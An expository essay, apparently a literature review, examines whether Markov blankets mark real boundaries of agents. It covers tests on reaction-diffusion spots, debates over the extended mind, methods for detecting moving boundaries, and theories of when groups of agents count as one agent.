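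Pearson measured the average concentration of activator in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it. For the boundary, he used the flux, the net amount of each chemical diffusing across the edge. He then checked whether the inside and outside were conditionally independent given the flux. One long run gave 96,315 observations of spots, and 2,500 further runs gave over 1.4 million more.

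By the linear measure, the flux did part of the job. The correlation between inside and outside was about −0.24, and taking the flux into account weakened it to about −0.19. This removed roughly 38 to 40% of the variance that the two shared. But a correlation misses relationships that are not straight lines, so Pearson also estimated the mutual information, which detects dependence of any kind:

| What one already knows | Information shared by inside and outside (nats) |
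|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| The flux across the boundary | 0.130 |
| The concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

Knowing the flux increased the dependence between the inside and the outside by about 73%. Pearson attributes this to the flux being a collider, the statistical term for a common effect of two causes. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides. Suppose the flux is the inside concentration minus the outside one. Someone who knows only that the inside is at 5 may not be able to tell what the outside is, but if they also know that the flux is 2, they can work out that the outside is at 3. The concentrations at the boundary, by contrast, are a state through which influence can pass, and knowing them lowered the dependence, but only by about a fifth.

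Checks ruled out crowding, differences between spots, and changes that affected the whole surface at once as explanations for the result. When Pearson identified the spots by a different method, the linear effect became much weaker in one version of the analysis, but the flux still raised the mutual information from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

A thicker boundary did work. Pearson took the flux together with the average concentrations in a band around each spot, and measured how much the inside still shared with a ring beyond the band. A spot has a radius of about 21 pixels. For comparison, he did the same with discs of matching size placed where there was no spot:

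| Information still shared (nats) | No band, flux alone | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around a spot | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Around an empty disc | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

(True values cannot be negative, so the negative values in the table are estimation error.) A band about one radius thick screens a spot almost completely, as defenders of approximate blankets would predict. But empty patches of the surface also have blankets, and theirs are thinner. The screening comes from how chemicals diffuse and does not mark out the spots as individuals.

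Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards, which one might take as a sign of inference. A much simpler quantity, the difference between a spot's profile and the average, followed nearly the same curve. The free energy showed this pattern even though the thin boundary had failed as a blanket, so the pattern is not evidence that a blanket exists.

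The test has limits, most of which Pearson sets out. Its equations contain no randomness, while the theory assumes random fluctuations. It examines single instants, so it does not address the path version. It also reduces each region to one or two averages. This is mostly harmless for the inside and the outside, because averaging can hide a dependence but cannot create one, provided the regions are drawn independently of the values in them. But a full description of the boundary might screen the inside from the outside even where a summary does not. The test therefore counts against treating thin boundaries, described by flux or average concentration, as blankets in one model under one set of conditions, but it does not rule out every blanket.

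### What a decisive test would need

A better test would use a system that is subject to random kicks and held away from equilibrium, and would record its whole boundary over time. Researchers could then check whether the inside and outside are statistically independent given the boundary's present state, and if not, how much of the boundary's history they have to add. If a little history were enough, that would support the path version, while a dependence that remained would suggest that some influence was bypassing the boundary.

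Researchers would also have to choose the boundary, and how much remaining dependence counts as failure, before seeing the results. Otherwise they could keep trying variables until some set appeared to make inside and outside conditionally independent, which would leave them open to the objection, discussed in the next section, that a blanket can be fitted to anything. Automatic methods don't remove this problem. The algorithms in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* can follow a moving boundary, but they assume that the underlying dynamics have a blanket and don't allow any component to pass directly from inside to outside. Researchers could use them to propose a boundary from one half of a recording, then test it for conditional independence on the other half.

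Size is the hardest requirement to meet, because the defence of approximate blankets concerns systems with thousands of variables or more, and estimates of mutual information quickly become unreliable as variables are added. Researchers could start with models like the six-unit Ising system, enlarge them step by step, and check whether the dependence across a fixed kind of boundary shrinks, and whether it still shrinks far from equilibrium. Every such test should include Pearson's control, which checks whether an arbitrary patch of the same system is screened just as well. If it is, the blanket may be real, but it does not explain why one part of the system persists as a thing and another does not.

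## Is the boundary found in the world or chosen by the modeller?

Ashby thought that the line between an organism and its environment was partly arbitrary. The same may be true of Markov blankets, because researchers have to choose which variables to test before they can look for one. Yet many proponents of the free energy principle have treated blankets as real boundaries and used them to say where cells, minds and societies end. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that this confuses a Pearl blanket, which is a set of variables in a researcher's graphical model, with a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a boundary in the world between an agent and its surroundings.

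### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Their example of a Pearl blanket uses a burglar alarm that detects movement in a house. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause the movement, and a power surge can also set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, may phone the owner if they hear it. The Markov blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Once the owner knows about those four, a call from Gloria gives no further information about whether anything moved.

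The four variables in the blanket (the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge) do not form a physical boundary around the movement. The blanket also depends on how finely the model describes the house. If someone adds a variable for the signal from the motion sensor to the alarm, and movement affects the alarm only through this signal, the smallest blanket becomes the burglar, the cat and the signal. The alarm and the power surge are no longer in it, although nothing in the house has changed.

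This is a problem when someone treats a blanket as the edge of an agent. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick. Commands from the patient's brain can act on the same neurons. Bruineberg and colleagues draw this as a graph, first taking the brain's command as the internal state. The spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is their other parent, so the hammer becomes part of the patient's blanket. If the spinal neurons are internal instead, the hammer and the brain's command are both parents and have the same mathematical status. Anything else that could move the leg, such as a kick from another person, also becomes part of the blanket.

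The graph is arguably too crude, since the hammer strikes a tendon and affects the neurons through several further steps, but a finer graph only moves the boundary. If the boundary always lies at the cause nearest to the brain, it ends up at the chemicals in the nearest synapse.

Bruineberg and colleagues find similar choices in Friston's primordial soup. Friston ignored the forces between the subsystems when he looked for the blanket, and he decided in advance how many subsystems would be internal. He then attributed the resulting blanket to the soup itself. Bruineberg and colleagues call this reification, treating something abstract as if it were concrete.

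Pearl's definition covers only variables and probabilities, not agents, sensing or acting, so it cannot show that whatever lies inside a blanket is an agent. A theorist can add a premise that it is, but the conclusion then depends on that premise. Bruineberg and colleagues don't object to this if the premises are explicit. They complain that proponents move between the statistical idea of a blanket and the idea of a blanket as an agent's boundary without noticing. Ramstead and his co-authors write in one passage of "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries" and in another of "placing our Markov blanket around *Homo sapiens*".

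The argument is right about what the mathematics can prove, but blankets are still more than a convenience. Researchers choose the variables, the timescale and the boundary to test, but whether the inside and outside are independent given that boundary is then a matter of fact. Pearson chose the flux as the boundary of his chemical spots, and it failed this test.

### The Markov blanket trick

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly that the free energy principle is not the general principle its proponents take it to be. They think it seems general only because its proponents can draw a blanket around anything and then describe what is inside as making inferences.

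Ramstead replied in *One person's modus ponens* (2022) that their argument is valid but has a flawed premise, and that newer work on the free energy principle supports a response. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, which he co-wrote the same year, argues that almost all large systems have blankets. That claim may defend the scope of the principle, but it makes the charge of triviality harder to answer, because having a blanket then does little to distinguish a system, and Pearson's empty patches had better blankets than his spots did.

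Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) defends blankets as actual boundaries in a different way. He argues that whether they are real depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment, and that this distinction needs a metaphysical foundation and a realist view of science. His position is coherent, but it adds the kind of premise that Bruineberg and colleagues asked for.

### A blind person's cane

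These disagreements affect the debate over the extended mind, the idea that a person's mind can include things outside the body. When the tip of a blind person's cane hits a kerb, the jolt travels up the shaft to receptors in the hand, which send a signal to the brain. If the kerb affects the brain only through this chain, the full history of any link separates what comes before it from what comes after. The mathematics therefore allows a boundary at the tip of the cane, the handle, the skin or any of several points along the nerves.

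Philosophers have used blankets to defend different boundaries. Hohwy puts the boundary at the receptors, so the brain has to infer the cane and even the state of the person's own body as hidden causes. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, also start from the idea that perception and action form the mind's boundary. But they conclude that this boundary is nested and can sometimes include parts of the environment, which could include a cane used for both perceiving and acting. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, says that the boundary shifts. While the person is using the cane, it marks one limit of the evidence available to the brain. If the person loses the cane, it falls outside that limit and the brain has less evidence to use.

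One of Hohwy's objections to extending the mind, which he first raised about notebooks and smartphones, is that such objects do not seem to take part in minimising prediction error, the mismatch between what the brain predicts and what it senses. Clark replies that a part of a system can be useful without predicting anything. Some birds swallow stones to grind up their food, and these inert stones help keep the birds alive. A cane could contribute in the same way. The comparison shows that a cane can belong to a larger system that maintains itself, but the stones are part of the bird's digestion, not its mind. Clark must also claim that the cane contributes to thinking or perceiving.

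Hohwy finds it unattractive for an object to be both part of the mind and something the mind represents. He thinks this would produce two overlapping agents, one with the object and one without it. Clark answers that a single agent persists as a process that keeps rebuilding its boundary, so an object such as a cane can be inside the boundary at one time and outside it at another.

That works for a cane that someone uses and then loses. It works less well if the person notices a crack in the handle while tapping along the pavement, because the cane is then both a means and an object of perception. But a hand can also be both, since someone can feel a scratch on it while using it to feel something else. So anyone who counts the hand as part of the mind can't exclude the cane for being both. Hohwy excludes the hand and the cane, but the blanket alone cannot justify this.

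Clark makes a similar point with an experiment by Havas and colleagues, who used Botox to stiffen people's faces. The people then took longer to read emotional sentences, such as one about a close friend in hospital. Facial movements seem to help people understand such sentences, but this leaves open whether the movements are part of the understanding or only supply input to it. Clark says that asking whether the face lies inside the mind's Markov blanket just restates that question.

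*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". It argues that agents need a causal picture of both the world and their own boundary to work out what their actions have done. The cane's user, for example, has to distinguish a jolt caused by swinging the cane from one caused by a passer-by kicking it. This account makes the boundary easier to investigate, because researchers could test which jolts people attribute to themselves, but it leaves out any living thing too simple to have such a picture.

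### Does depending on a model make a boundary arbitrary?

One commentator on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper replied that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions does not make a boundary arbitrary. Biologists already work with more than one boundary. Clark points out that the digestive and immune systems have different boundaries within the same body, and a doctor who needs both does not have to decide which is the real one. The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the hope that Markov blankets alone would settle where the mind ends.

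Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, put Pearl and Friston blankets at the two ends of a continuum. A researcher can start by using a blanket as a convenient tool and then add features of the real boundary, such as the processes by which a cell makes its membrane. The result is still a model, but its claims about the world are more specific.

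They make a similar distinction between being a model and having one. An observer can describe a Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of an engine, as being a model of its environment. A brain that predicts its own input is better described as having a model. Seth and colleagues would accept this second description if it led to new, testable predictions. By the same standard, drawing one boundary around the person and cane would be worthwhile if it predicted something that treating them separately did not.

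In his 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff argues that we can describe the brain as making inferences only by idealising it. Friston replies in *The Physics of 'As If'* that an "as if" description can be exact at the right scale. An astronomer can treat the Moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, while someone planning a landing needs to know about the craters. Friston thinks it is similarly exact to say that groups of neurons behave as if they were making inferences, because the equations for their activity are equivalent to equations for inference.

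The comparison slightly overstates the case, since the Moon's uneven shape has small effects on its motion, but a description can leave out details and still be accurate about what it covers. The bigger problem is that the astronomer already knows which object is the Moon. Friston likewise begins by defining an observer as something that has a Markov blanket. His defence supports describing what happens inside a given blanket as inference, but it doesn't help choose the blanket.

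### An agent that can turn left or right

Choosing a blanket is especially hard when the agent moves. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets cannot represent a moving agent's boundary in models where each variable describes one place at one time. The difficulty does not arise if the agent stays still or follows a predictable path, because the modeller can draw the blanket around the path.

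Suppose an ant comes to a fork and turns left if it smells food there and right if it does not. The model has one variable for each path at noon. If the Markov blanket encloses both variables, it always includes a stretch of path without the ant. If it encloses only the variable for the left-hand path, it misses the ant whenever the ant turns right. So no fixed set of places and times contains all of the ant and nothing else.

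A Markov blanket depends on the probabilities in the model before anyone learns the values of the variables, so finding out which way the ant went doesn't help identify one. For someone who knows every value, no further information can change any estimate, so every set of variables is trivially a blanket.

The only solution Demski saw was to start with a model in which one variable represents the agent wherever it goes. But anyone with such a model has already found the agent, so they don't need a Markov blanket to locate it.

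John Wentworth, another researcher on agency, replied that Demski's definition was too narrow. A blanket can be any variable that makes the inside and outside conditionally independent, including one calculated from many others. It does not have to be a set of nodes in the original graph. Demski gave the temperature of an agent's skin as an example. For the ant, this variable would equal the temperature on the left-hand path if the ant is there and on the right-hand path if it is not. Demski later added a note to the original argument, conceding that it had unnecessarily assumed a blanket must correspond neatly to a causal model.

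The concession created a new problem. In a causal graph, the arrows show which parts of the boundary carry influence inwards and which carry it outwards. A variable calculated from many others may not correspond to any node in the graph, and Demski thought it would then be difficult to separate inputs from outputs. (That separation matters for Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary, which a later section covers.)

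They also disagreed about whether one must already know where the agent is. Wentworth thought that anyone who knew which variables formed the blanket would presumably know the agent's location too. Demski replied that one can know that variables such as skin temperature form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Both have a point, since nobody needs to know in advance which way the ant will turn, but calculating its surface temperature requires a rule for finding the ant.

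The ant's location may also have to be part of the blanket. Suppose hungrier ants more often turn left and take the seeds there. An ant's hunger is then related to the number of seeds left on that path, even once we know its surface temperature. The relationship disappears once we also know which way the ant turned, provided hunger affects the seeds only through that turn.

### Learning a moving boundary from data

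In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Ramstead try to learn from data where an object is. They accept that a blanket alone does not make something an object, because every small element of a system has one at every moment. They therefore add a preference for the simplest description of the whole system.

1. A researcher records many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse.
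2. The model summarises them with three sets of hidden variables, one each for the environment, the boundary and the interior. The environment and the interior can influence each other only through the boundary.
3. At each moment, every element has a label that assigns it to one of the three. The label determines which hidden variables account for its measurements, and it can change over time.
4. The algorithm estimates the labels from the hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the labels, and then updates the rules by which both change. It repeats this 50 times.
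5. Beck and Ramstead run the whole procedure at least ten times and keep the result with the best score. The score rises as the model fits the data better and falls as the model becomes more complicated.

This score is the negative of the variational free energy of the researcher's model of the data. The object itself need not be inferring anything. Beck and Ramstead draw a related distinction between the claim that things minimise surprise and the claim that labelling them minimises the observer's surprise.

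They tested the method on four simulations, including Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other.

| Simulation | What the algorithm labelled as an object | What it labelled as the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common result | the moving balls, on whichever side they were | balls at the moment of collision |
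| Newton's cradle, second most common result | the moving balls on one side only | the stationary balls |
| Burning fuse | the flame | the front and back of the burning zone |
| Lorenz system | the state while it circled one of two regions | the passage between the regions |
| Particles forming a cell-like cluster | five objects, including two forms of membrane and two forms of nucleus | a separate boundary for each object |

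The fuse is the most impressive case. A flame burns new fuel at every moment, so no fixed part of the fuse belongs to it for long. The labels moved with the flame, and when one flame went out, its label disappeared. Eisenstat's argument seemed to rule out this kind of moving boundary. In some runs, the algorithm instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but those solutions scored lower.

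The term "object" applies loosely in the other results. In the Lorenz system, the algorithm divided the history of a single moving point into two phases, and either phase could equally well have been the environment. The five balls in Newton's cradle last throughout, but the algorithm grouped them by how they were moving. An older method, which used fixed blankets based on the forces between the balls, always found one object centred on the middle ball.

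The cell-like cluster came from Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract and repel one another depending on their distance. When the cluster's membrane grew rotating, whip-like structures, the algorithm gave the membrane a new label, though a biologist would probably say the same membrane had changed shape. The algorithm can follow an object through space, but it may treat two stages of the same object as different things, as someone might with a caterpillar and a butterfly.

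Researchers still decide what to measure, how many objects to allow and how many hidden variables to give each one. The scoring can correct some of these choices. For instance, Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects in the cell-like cluster, and the algorithm used only five. But the scoring cannot make up for a variable that nobody recorded.

The preference for simplicity is also a choice. Beck and Ramstead say that good labels help people predict and compress data, and they do not claim that the labelled objects have any special metaphysical status. But the current version of the algorithm does not predict reliably. It uses linear rules of motion and treats any departure from them as noise, and without new data its labels soon drift towards the same uninformative probabilities. The tests therefore show that it can describe recorded events sensibly, but not that its boundaries help to forecast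 new ones.

### Causal blankets

*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) instead starts with a researcher dividing a system into two parts, X and Y, which might be an ant and its surroundings. The method then finds what each part's past contributes to the other's next state.

Suppose the ant has four internal states. Two of them make it pick up a seed, and the other two make it walk on. Only the difference between picking up and walking on matters for predicting the seeds, so the four states reduce to two, which are the ant's active states. The method finds sensory states in the same way, by grouping past surroundings that have the same effect on what the ant does next. In general it groups whole histories, because a system may respond to events long past. The active and sensory states together are the causal blanket.

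Rosas and colleagues prove that every division of a system into two parts has exactly one causal blanket, apart from differences in naming, even if the system is not at steady state. Their method also allows an ant to remember a place that is not currently affecting its senses or actions. An ordinary Markov blanket at a single instant rules this out, because any information the inside shares with the outside must also be present in the blanket's current state.

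Some divisions suit this description better than others. Write X′ and Y′ for the next states of the two parts. The information that the causal blanket fails to account for is

I(X′; Y′ | past of X, past of Y)

This is the information that the next states share even when both pasts are known. For example, two lamps might always be in the same state, which is set at random each minute. Neither lamp's past helps predict the other, so the causal blanket is empty, but the lamps share one bit that it leaves out. If the quantity is zero, the histories of X and Y are independent given the causal blanket, which is then also a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense. A high value may mean that the two parts work as a single system, or only that the researcher measured too infrequently.

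This removes the choice of blanket once someone has chosen the two parts, but someone still has to choose the parts. The front half of an ant and everything else also have a causal blanket. Comparing the leftover information for different divisions could rule out some bad ones, but a low value is not enough to identify an agent. Two ants on different continents would score zero because they don't interact.

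The name "causal" can also mislead. Rosas and colleagues point out that unless the measurements cover the whole system, the method shows only which parts help to predict which others. If something unmeasured drives two parts, one part's past may predict the other's future without affecting it. The method gives the blanket a direction, which Demski had wanted, but a researcher would still have to intervene to confirm that the direction is causal.

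### How much choice remains

Both methods make it harder to say that researchers can put the boundary wherever they like. Two researchers who use the same recordings and scoring rule should get the same boundary for the flame, and either could discover that their first guess was wrong. They could also repeat the analysis with other variables. A boundary that kept reappearing would depend less on any one choice of variables than one that appeared only once.

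But Bruineberg and colleagues were right that choosing the boundary requires a criterion besides the blanket. Beck and Ramstead agree that one must "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" to choose it. They add simplicity as a criterion, while Rosas and colleagues leave the division to the researcher and measure how well it works.

The example of the cane shows why the added principle matters. Treating the person and the cane as one object might give the simplest account of how they move along a pavement, but treating them as two might be simpler once the person sits down and puts the cane aside. Neither result would show whether the cane had been part of the person's mind, because both concern movement rather than thinking.

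## When does a group of agents count as one agent?

A boundary can enclose several agents at once. People who call a group an agent may mean that a boundary separates it from its surroundings, that it behaves as if it had beliefs and goals, or that it maintains itself. The free energy view tends to run these claims together, because it attributes beliefs to anything that keeps a Markov blanket. But a group can meet one condition without meeting the others:

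| Group | Has a clear boundary | Acts as if it had goals | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd in a shopping mall | yes, while the doors are shut | no | no |
| Corporation | partly, since contractors and suppliers blur it | often | partly, since it replaces its staff but does not produce them |
| Harvester ant colony | doubtful, given its nest and stored seeds | yes | yes |

A company that exists to build one bridge and then closes has a goal but no lasting way to maintain itself. Farming, transport and schooling form a network whose parts sustain one another, but it is hard to say what goal the network as a whole pursues.

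### A test based on prediction

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, admits in *Hierarchical Agency* that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a composite agent from a mere collection of agents. He uses a practical test based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that we can predict a thing from physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit says he calls something an agent when describing it in terms of beliefs and desires is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat. In a composite agent, such descriptions are useful for both the parts and the whole.

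A colony counts as one agent because assuming that it is gathering food lets us predict much that would be hard to work out from thousands of separate encounters. A random crowd does not count, since we can predict its behavior better from the individuals and the physics of crowding.

A group does not count as one agent just because its members are agents. A comment on *Hierarchical Agency* gives an example in which two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a coin. Tossing can be the best choice for each player if each believes that the other would counter any definite choice. But the pair, treated as a single chooser, has no opponent. Whatever it wants, some combination of heads and tails must be at least as good as tossing both coins. Tossing both is therefore never the pair's uniquely best choice, so a goal explains what each player does but not what the pair does.

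### A hundred gamblers treated as one

Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of describing a group as an agent into a measurement in *As One and Many*. They simulated groups of 4, 8, 16 or 100 agents playing a slot machine with three arms. One arm gave the usually preferred outcome 80% of the time, and the other two each gave it 20%. The agents already knew these odds, so they had nothing to learn.

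Waade and colleagues built the group's blanket by hand. A sensory agent passed each outcome to the internal agents, and each internal agent voted for an arm. An active agent then picked an arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. Finally, the team treated the record of the group's outcomes and choices as the behaviour of one gambler, and fitted to it the same kind of model that the internal agents used.

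They estimated one parameter, action precision (α), which measures how reliably an agent takes the action it considers best. At α = 0 an agent chooses at random, and at high values it almost always takes the best action. To check the method, they first simulated single agents with known values. They recovered α well between 0 and 1. Above 1 the estimates tended to land near 2 or 4 whatever the true value, because an agent that already chooses almost without error behaves the same when α rises further. They therefore kept the members' values between 0 and 1. *As One and Many* reports four experiments:

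| What the experiment varied | Estimated precision of the group |
|---|---|
| Nothing (identical members) | the same as each member's |
| The members' precision | rises with the members' average, but more slowly |
| The voting rule (most votes wins) | rises much faster than the average, especially in large groups |
| The outcomes that members prefer | much lower than the members' |

The first result was guaranteed, because drawing one vote at random from identical voters gives the same odds as asking any one of them. The result confirms that the method works. In the third experiment, individual errors cancel out when many members vote and the majority decides.

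Waade and colleagues suggest that the slower rise in the second experiment may come from how they generated the members' values, which put more members below the average than above it. Averaging the votes can also slow the rise. For example, suppose an agent with α = 1 picks the best arm 98% of the time and an agent with α = 0 picks it a third of the time. A group with equal numbers of each picks it about 66% of the time. A single agent with α = 0.29 would do the same, although the average α of the group's members is 0.5.

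The fourth experiment shows the method's main limit. Suppose half the members reliably choose the best arm, while the other half want the opposite outcome and split their votes evenly between the other two arms. The group then picks the arms 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, exactly as a single hesitant agent with α = 0.15 would. The fitted model therefore represents a group of decisive members in conflict as one nearly indifferent agent.

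Fitting the model also means assuming that the group is an agent. The fit always returns some value of α, and Waade and colleagues did not compare their group model with one that described only the members. The study therefore measures what kind of agent a group resembles but does not test whether it is useful to call the group an agent.

### Schools of fish and trails of ants

Waade and colleagues could separate the group's observations from its actions because they had built the group that way. A school of fish has no such built-in division. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) simulates schools in which each agent tracks the average distance to its neighbours in each of four sectors of its field of view. The agent expects each distance to settle at a preferred value, and it turns to bring what it senses closer to what it expects. Attraction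 to distant neighbours and avoidance of close ones follow from this expectation, without being written in as rules.

The schools swam together in one direction or circled a common centre, depending on how precise the agents assumed their senses were. They tended to break up when this assumed precision was too low or too high.

In another experiment, only some agents could sense a distant target. The school reached it more often when the share of these informed agents was larger. Accuracy was best when agents gave their neighbours a moderate weight. If the weight was too high, they ignored the informed few. If it was too low, the school split and the informed agents reached the target without the rest. Heins and colleagues also let agents adjust their assumptions about sensory noise as they swam. These schools turned more sharply when the experimenters disturbed individual members, and the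 size of the turn reflected the size of the disturbance more closely.

The school thus passes information from a few members to the rest. Such coordinated movement is weak evidence of a shared goal, even though an observer might describe the school as one animal seeking a target. *Collective foraging of active particles trained by reinforcement learning* describes an experiment with real self-propelled particles, each rewarded only for its own food. The particles formed a flock on the way to the food and circled once they reached it. Following others was useful to a particle because a neighbour might have information it lacked.

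The claim that a group has a goal of its own is more plausible for ant colonies, since selection acts on whole colonies. Yet *Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021) models the decisions of single ants. The simulated ants started from a nest at the foot of a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Each ant sensed only its immediate surroundings and moved towards stronger scent, and ants carrying food laid a trail on the way home. The colony formed trails to the food although no ant had a map. Waade and colleagues propose fitting a model to the colony in this maze as if the colony were a single animal, which would test the claim directly.

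### Parts and wholes of the same kind

Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that could describe such cases at every level. It should represent a group by the same kind of object as its members, so that groups can join larger groups. These objects should have something like beliefs and goals. The theory should also be able to describe conflict between levels, such as when a group gains agency at its members' expense.

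Models of voting fail the first demand. They combine voters' preferences into a decision or a contract, but a contract has no beliefs or goals, so it cannot vote in a larger group. Inferring the group's goals from its votes can fail, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every voter's preferences are consistent. Voting models also describe influence only from the members to the group. Kulveit told Filan that these models cannot easily express what it means for a corporation to want its employees to be more loyal.

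Markets cover influence in both directions, because traders set prices and prices enrich or ruin traders. Kulveit considers them the best existing model of this kind, but too limited, because members of real groups also talk, make private deals and sabotage one another. He finds active inference promising because it describes everything at every level as beliefs.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a theory that meets the demand for a single kind of object. An agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and it favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability. A group is another distribution:

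P(o) = (1/Z) P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

Here o is an outcome, the weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent values an outcome at the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. It gains by joining the group if this value is higher on average under the group's probabilities than under its own.

Suppose two members with equal weights face three possible outcomes:

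| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Second member | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Group | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

The group concentrates probability on the outcome that both members favour, and each gains about 0.04 nats. But a shared favourite does not guarantee a gain. If one member's probabilities were 30%, 10% and 60%, and the other's were 10%, 30% and 60%, each would lose about 0.07 nats by joining.

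Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, two members who disagree can never both gain, because the group's probability always lies between theirs. If one member gives outcome A 60% and the other gives it 80%, the group's probability for A is higher than the first member's and lower than the second's. They also prove that a simple average of the members' probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, can never make some members better off without making others worse off. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights benefits them all.

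A member can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. Suppose the first member in the table is made of two equal parts. The first part gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of about 23%, 1% and 76%, and the second gives them about 3%, 1% and 96%. When the member joins the group, the first part gains about 0.14 nats and the second loses about 0.09. The second part loses because it alone favored C, the outcome that brought the group together, more strongly than the group does. Similarly, a coalition that benefits every department in it may not benefit all the people in those departments.

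The theory's weak point is that it treats what an agent expects as what it wants, although a person can expect rain and hope for sun. Lee and colleagues chose to measure wants this way to suit language models, which are trained to give high probability to the text in their training data. They use the measure to analyse how a model might contain opposed "personas". If a developer increases the weight of a helpful persona but the model's overall behaviour barely changes, either an opposed persona must gain weight or another helpful one must lose it to offset the increase. Lee and colleagues do not claim to have located such personas inside any particular model.

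### Markets, auctions and votes

In 2025, Richard Ngo, who developed that theory with two others, sketched a broader proposal that he calls coalitional agency, built from two existing theories. In his view, agents consist of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, which in turn consist of still smaller agents.

In expected utility theory, an agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and a utility for each outcome, and it picks the option with the highest average utility. Ngo uses the theory's tools for analysing conflict and bargaining but rejects its usual account of groups, in which the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible. Whoever's utility has more weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the group is indifferent between all divisions, so no choice of weights makes it prefer a fair one. Members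 also have a reason to lie about how much they want something.

Ngo proposes that the members instead agree on a procedure in which honesty is each member's best strategy. In "I cut, you choose", for example, the person cutting the cake has a reason to cut evenly, and nobody has to measure anyone's utility.

From active inference, Ngo takes the idea that beliefs and goals are made of the same material and develop together, with goals as the predictions an agent would sooner make true than revise. But active inference usually settles disagreements inside an agent by averaging, with more weight for the more confident parts. A part could then gain influence by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo suggests replacing the average with three mechanisms:

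| What the parts must settle | Mechanism | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen | prediction market | a part profits by correcting a wrong price |
| What to do | auction for control | one plan can direct every action it needs, and a part that bids too much for it loses |
| What to value | vote, with the winner drawn in proportion to vote shares | no later event can show which values were right |

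The market's prices would serve as the whole agent's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals, so the whole would be the same kind of thing as its parts. Ngo conjectures, but has not proved, that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this arrangement.

Ngo's proposed vote is close to the rule that Waade and colleagues used, under which a divided group looked like an indecisive gambler. It also resembles choosing a member at random, which Lee and colleagues proved can never benefit everyone. Ngo's version can avoid these problems because members can trade votes and support a compromise. But bargaining also rewards members who start from extreme positions to win concessions.

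### When the parts and the whole want different things

*A Variational Approach to Scripts* notes that the first demonstrations of group patterns in active inference required every member to have the same model. Like the simulation of 16 cells, they therefore avoided such conflict.

Kulveit's hardest example is a cult. Its members lose some of their agency to the group but approve of what they are doing when asked. Under a theory that takes the members' goals as given, the cult looks perfectly harmonious, because the members now want what it wants. Ngo's mechanisms have the same problem, because they combine whatever goals the parts hold, even if the whole produced those goals. To distinguish a cult from a harmonious group, a theory would have to account for how the members' goals changed after they joined and what else they could still do.

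Conflict can also start with a part, as in cancer. A procedure that rewards honest bidding does not restrain a cell that stops bidding and divides. Bodies limit this danger by starting from a single cell, which requires no agreement among the cells. Ngo's proposal assumes that members can understand a procedure and expect others to follow it, so it is more plausible for people than for cells.

Another difficulty is that a market may ruin its weak parts. Filan pointed out to Kulveit that one existing auction model of this kind, on which Ngo draws, gives every bidder a regular allowance, so a part that has lost repeatedly can bid again. The allowance keeps minority parts in the bidding, but it is a fairness rule that the auction did not generate.

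### Institutions that let millions cooperate

A theory built on similarities between cells, people and countries may leave out what is special about the largest groups. Selection could explain many cases of cooperation. Ants in a colony cooperate because selection acts on them together, and a company can plan ten years ahead if no rival can bankrupt it sooner. These examples don't explain how millions of strangers run a country that sends people to the Moon. Those strangers rely on laws, courts, money and shared ideas of fairness, which have no obvious counterpart in cells.

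Ngo can reply that institutions are decision procedures, and that his theory is about how agents choose them. This reply is good but incomplete. Even when a procedure is best for everyone who follows it, people still need to trust each other to follow it, and the theory does not yet explain how that trust spreads through a population too large for its members to bargain with one another.

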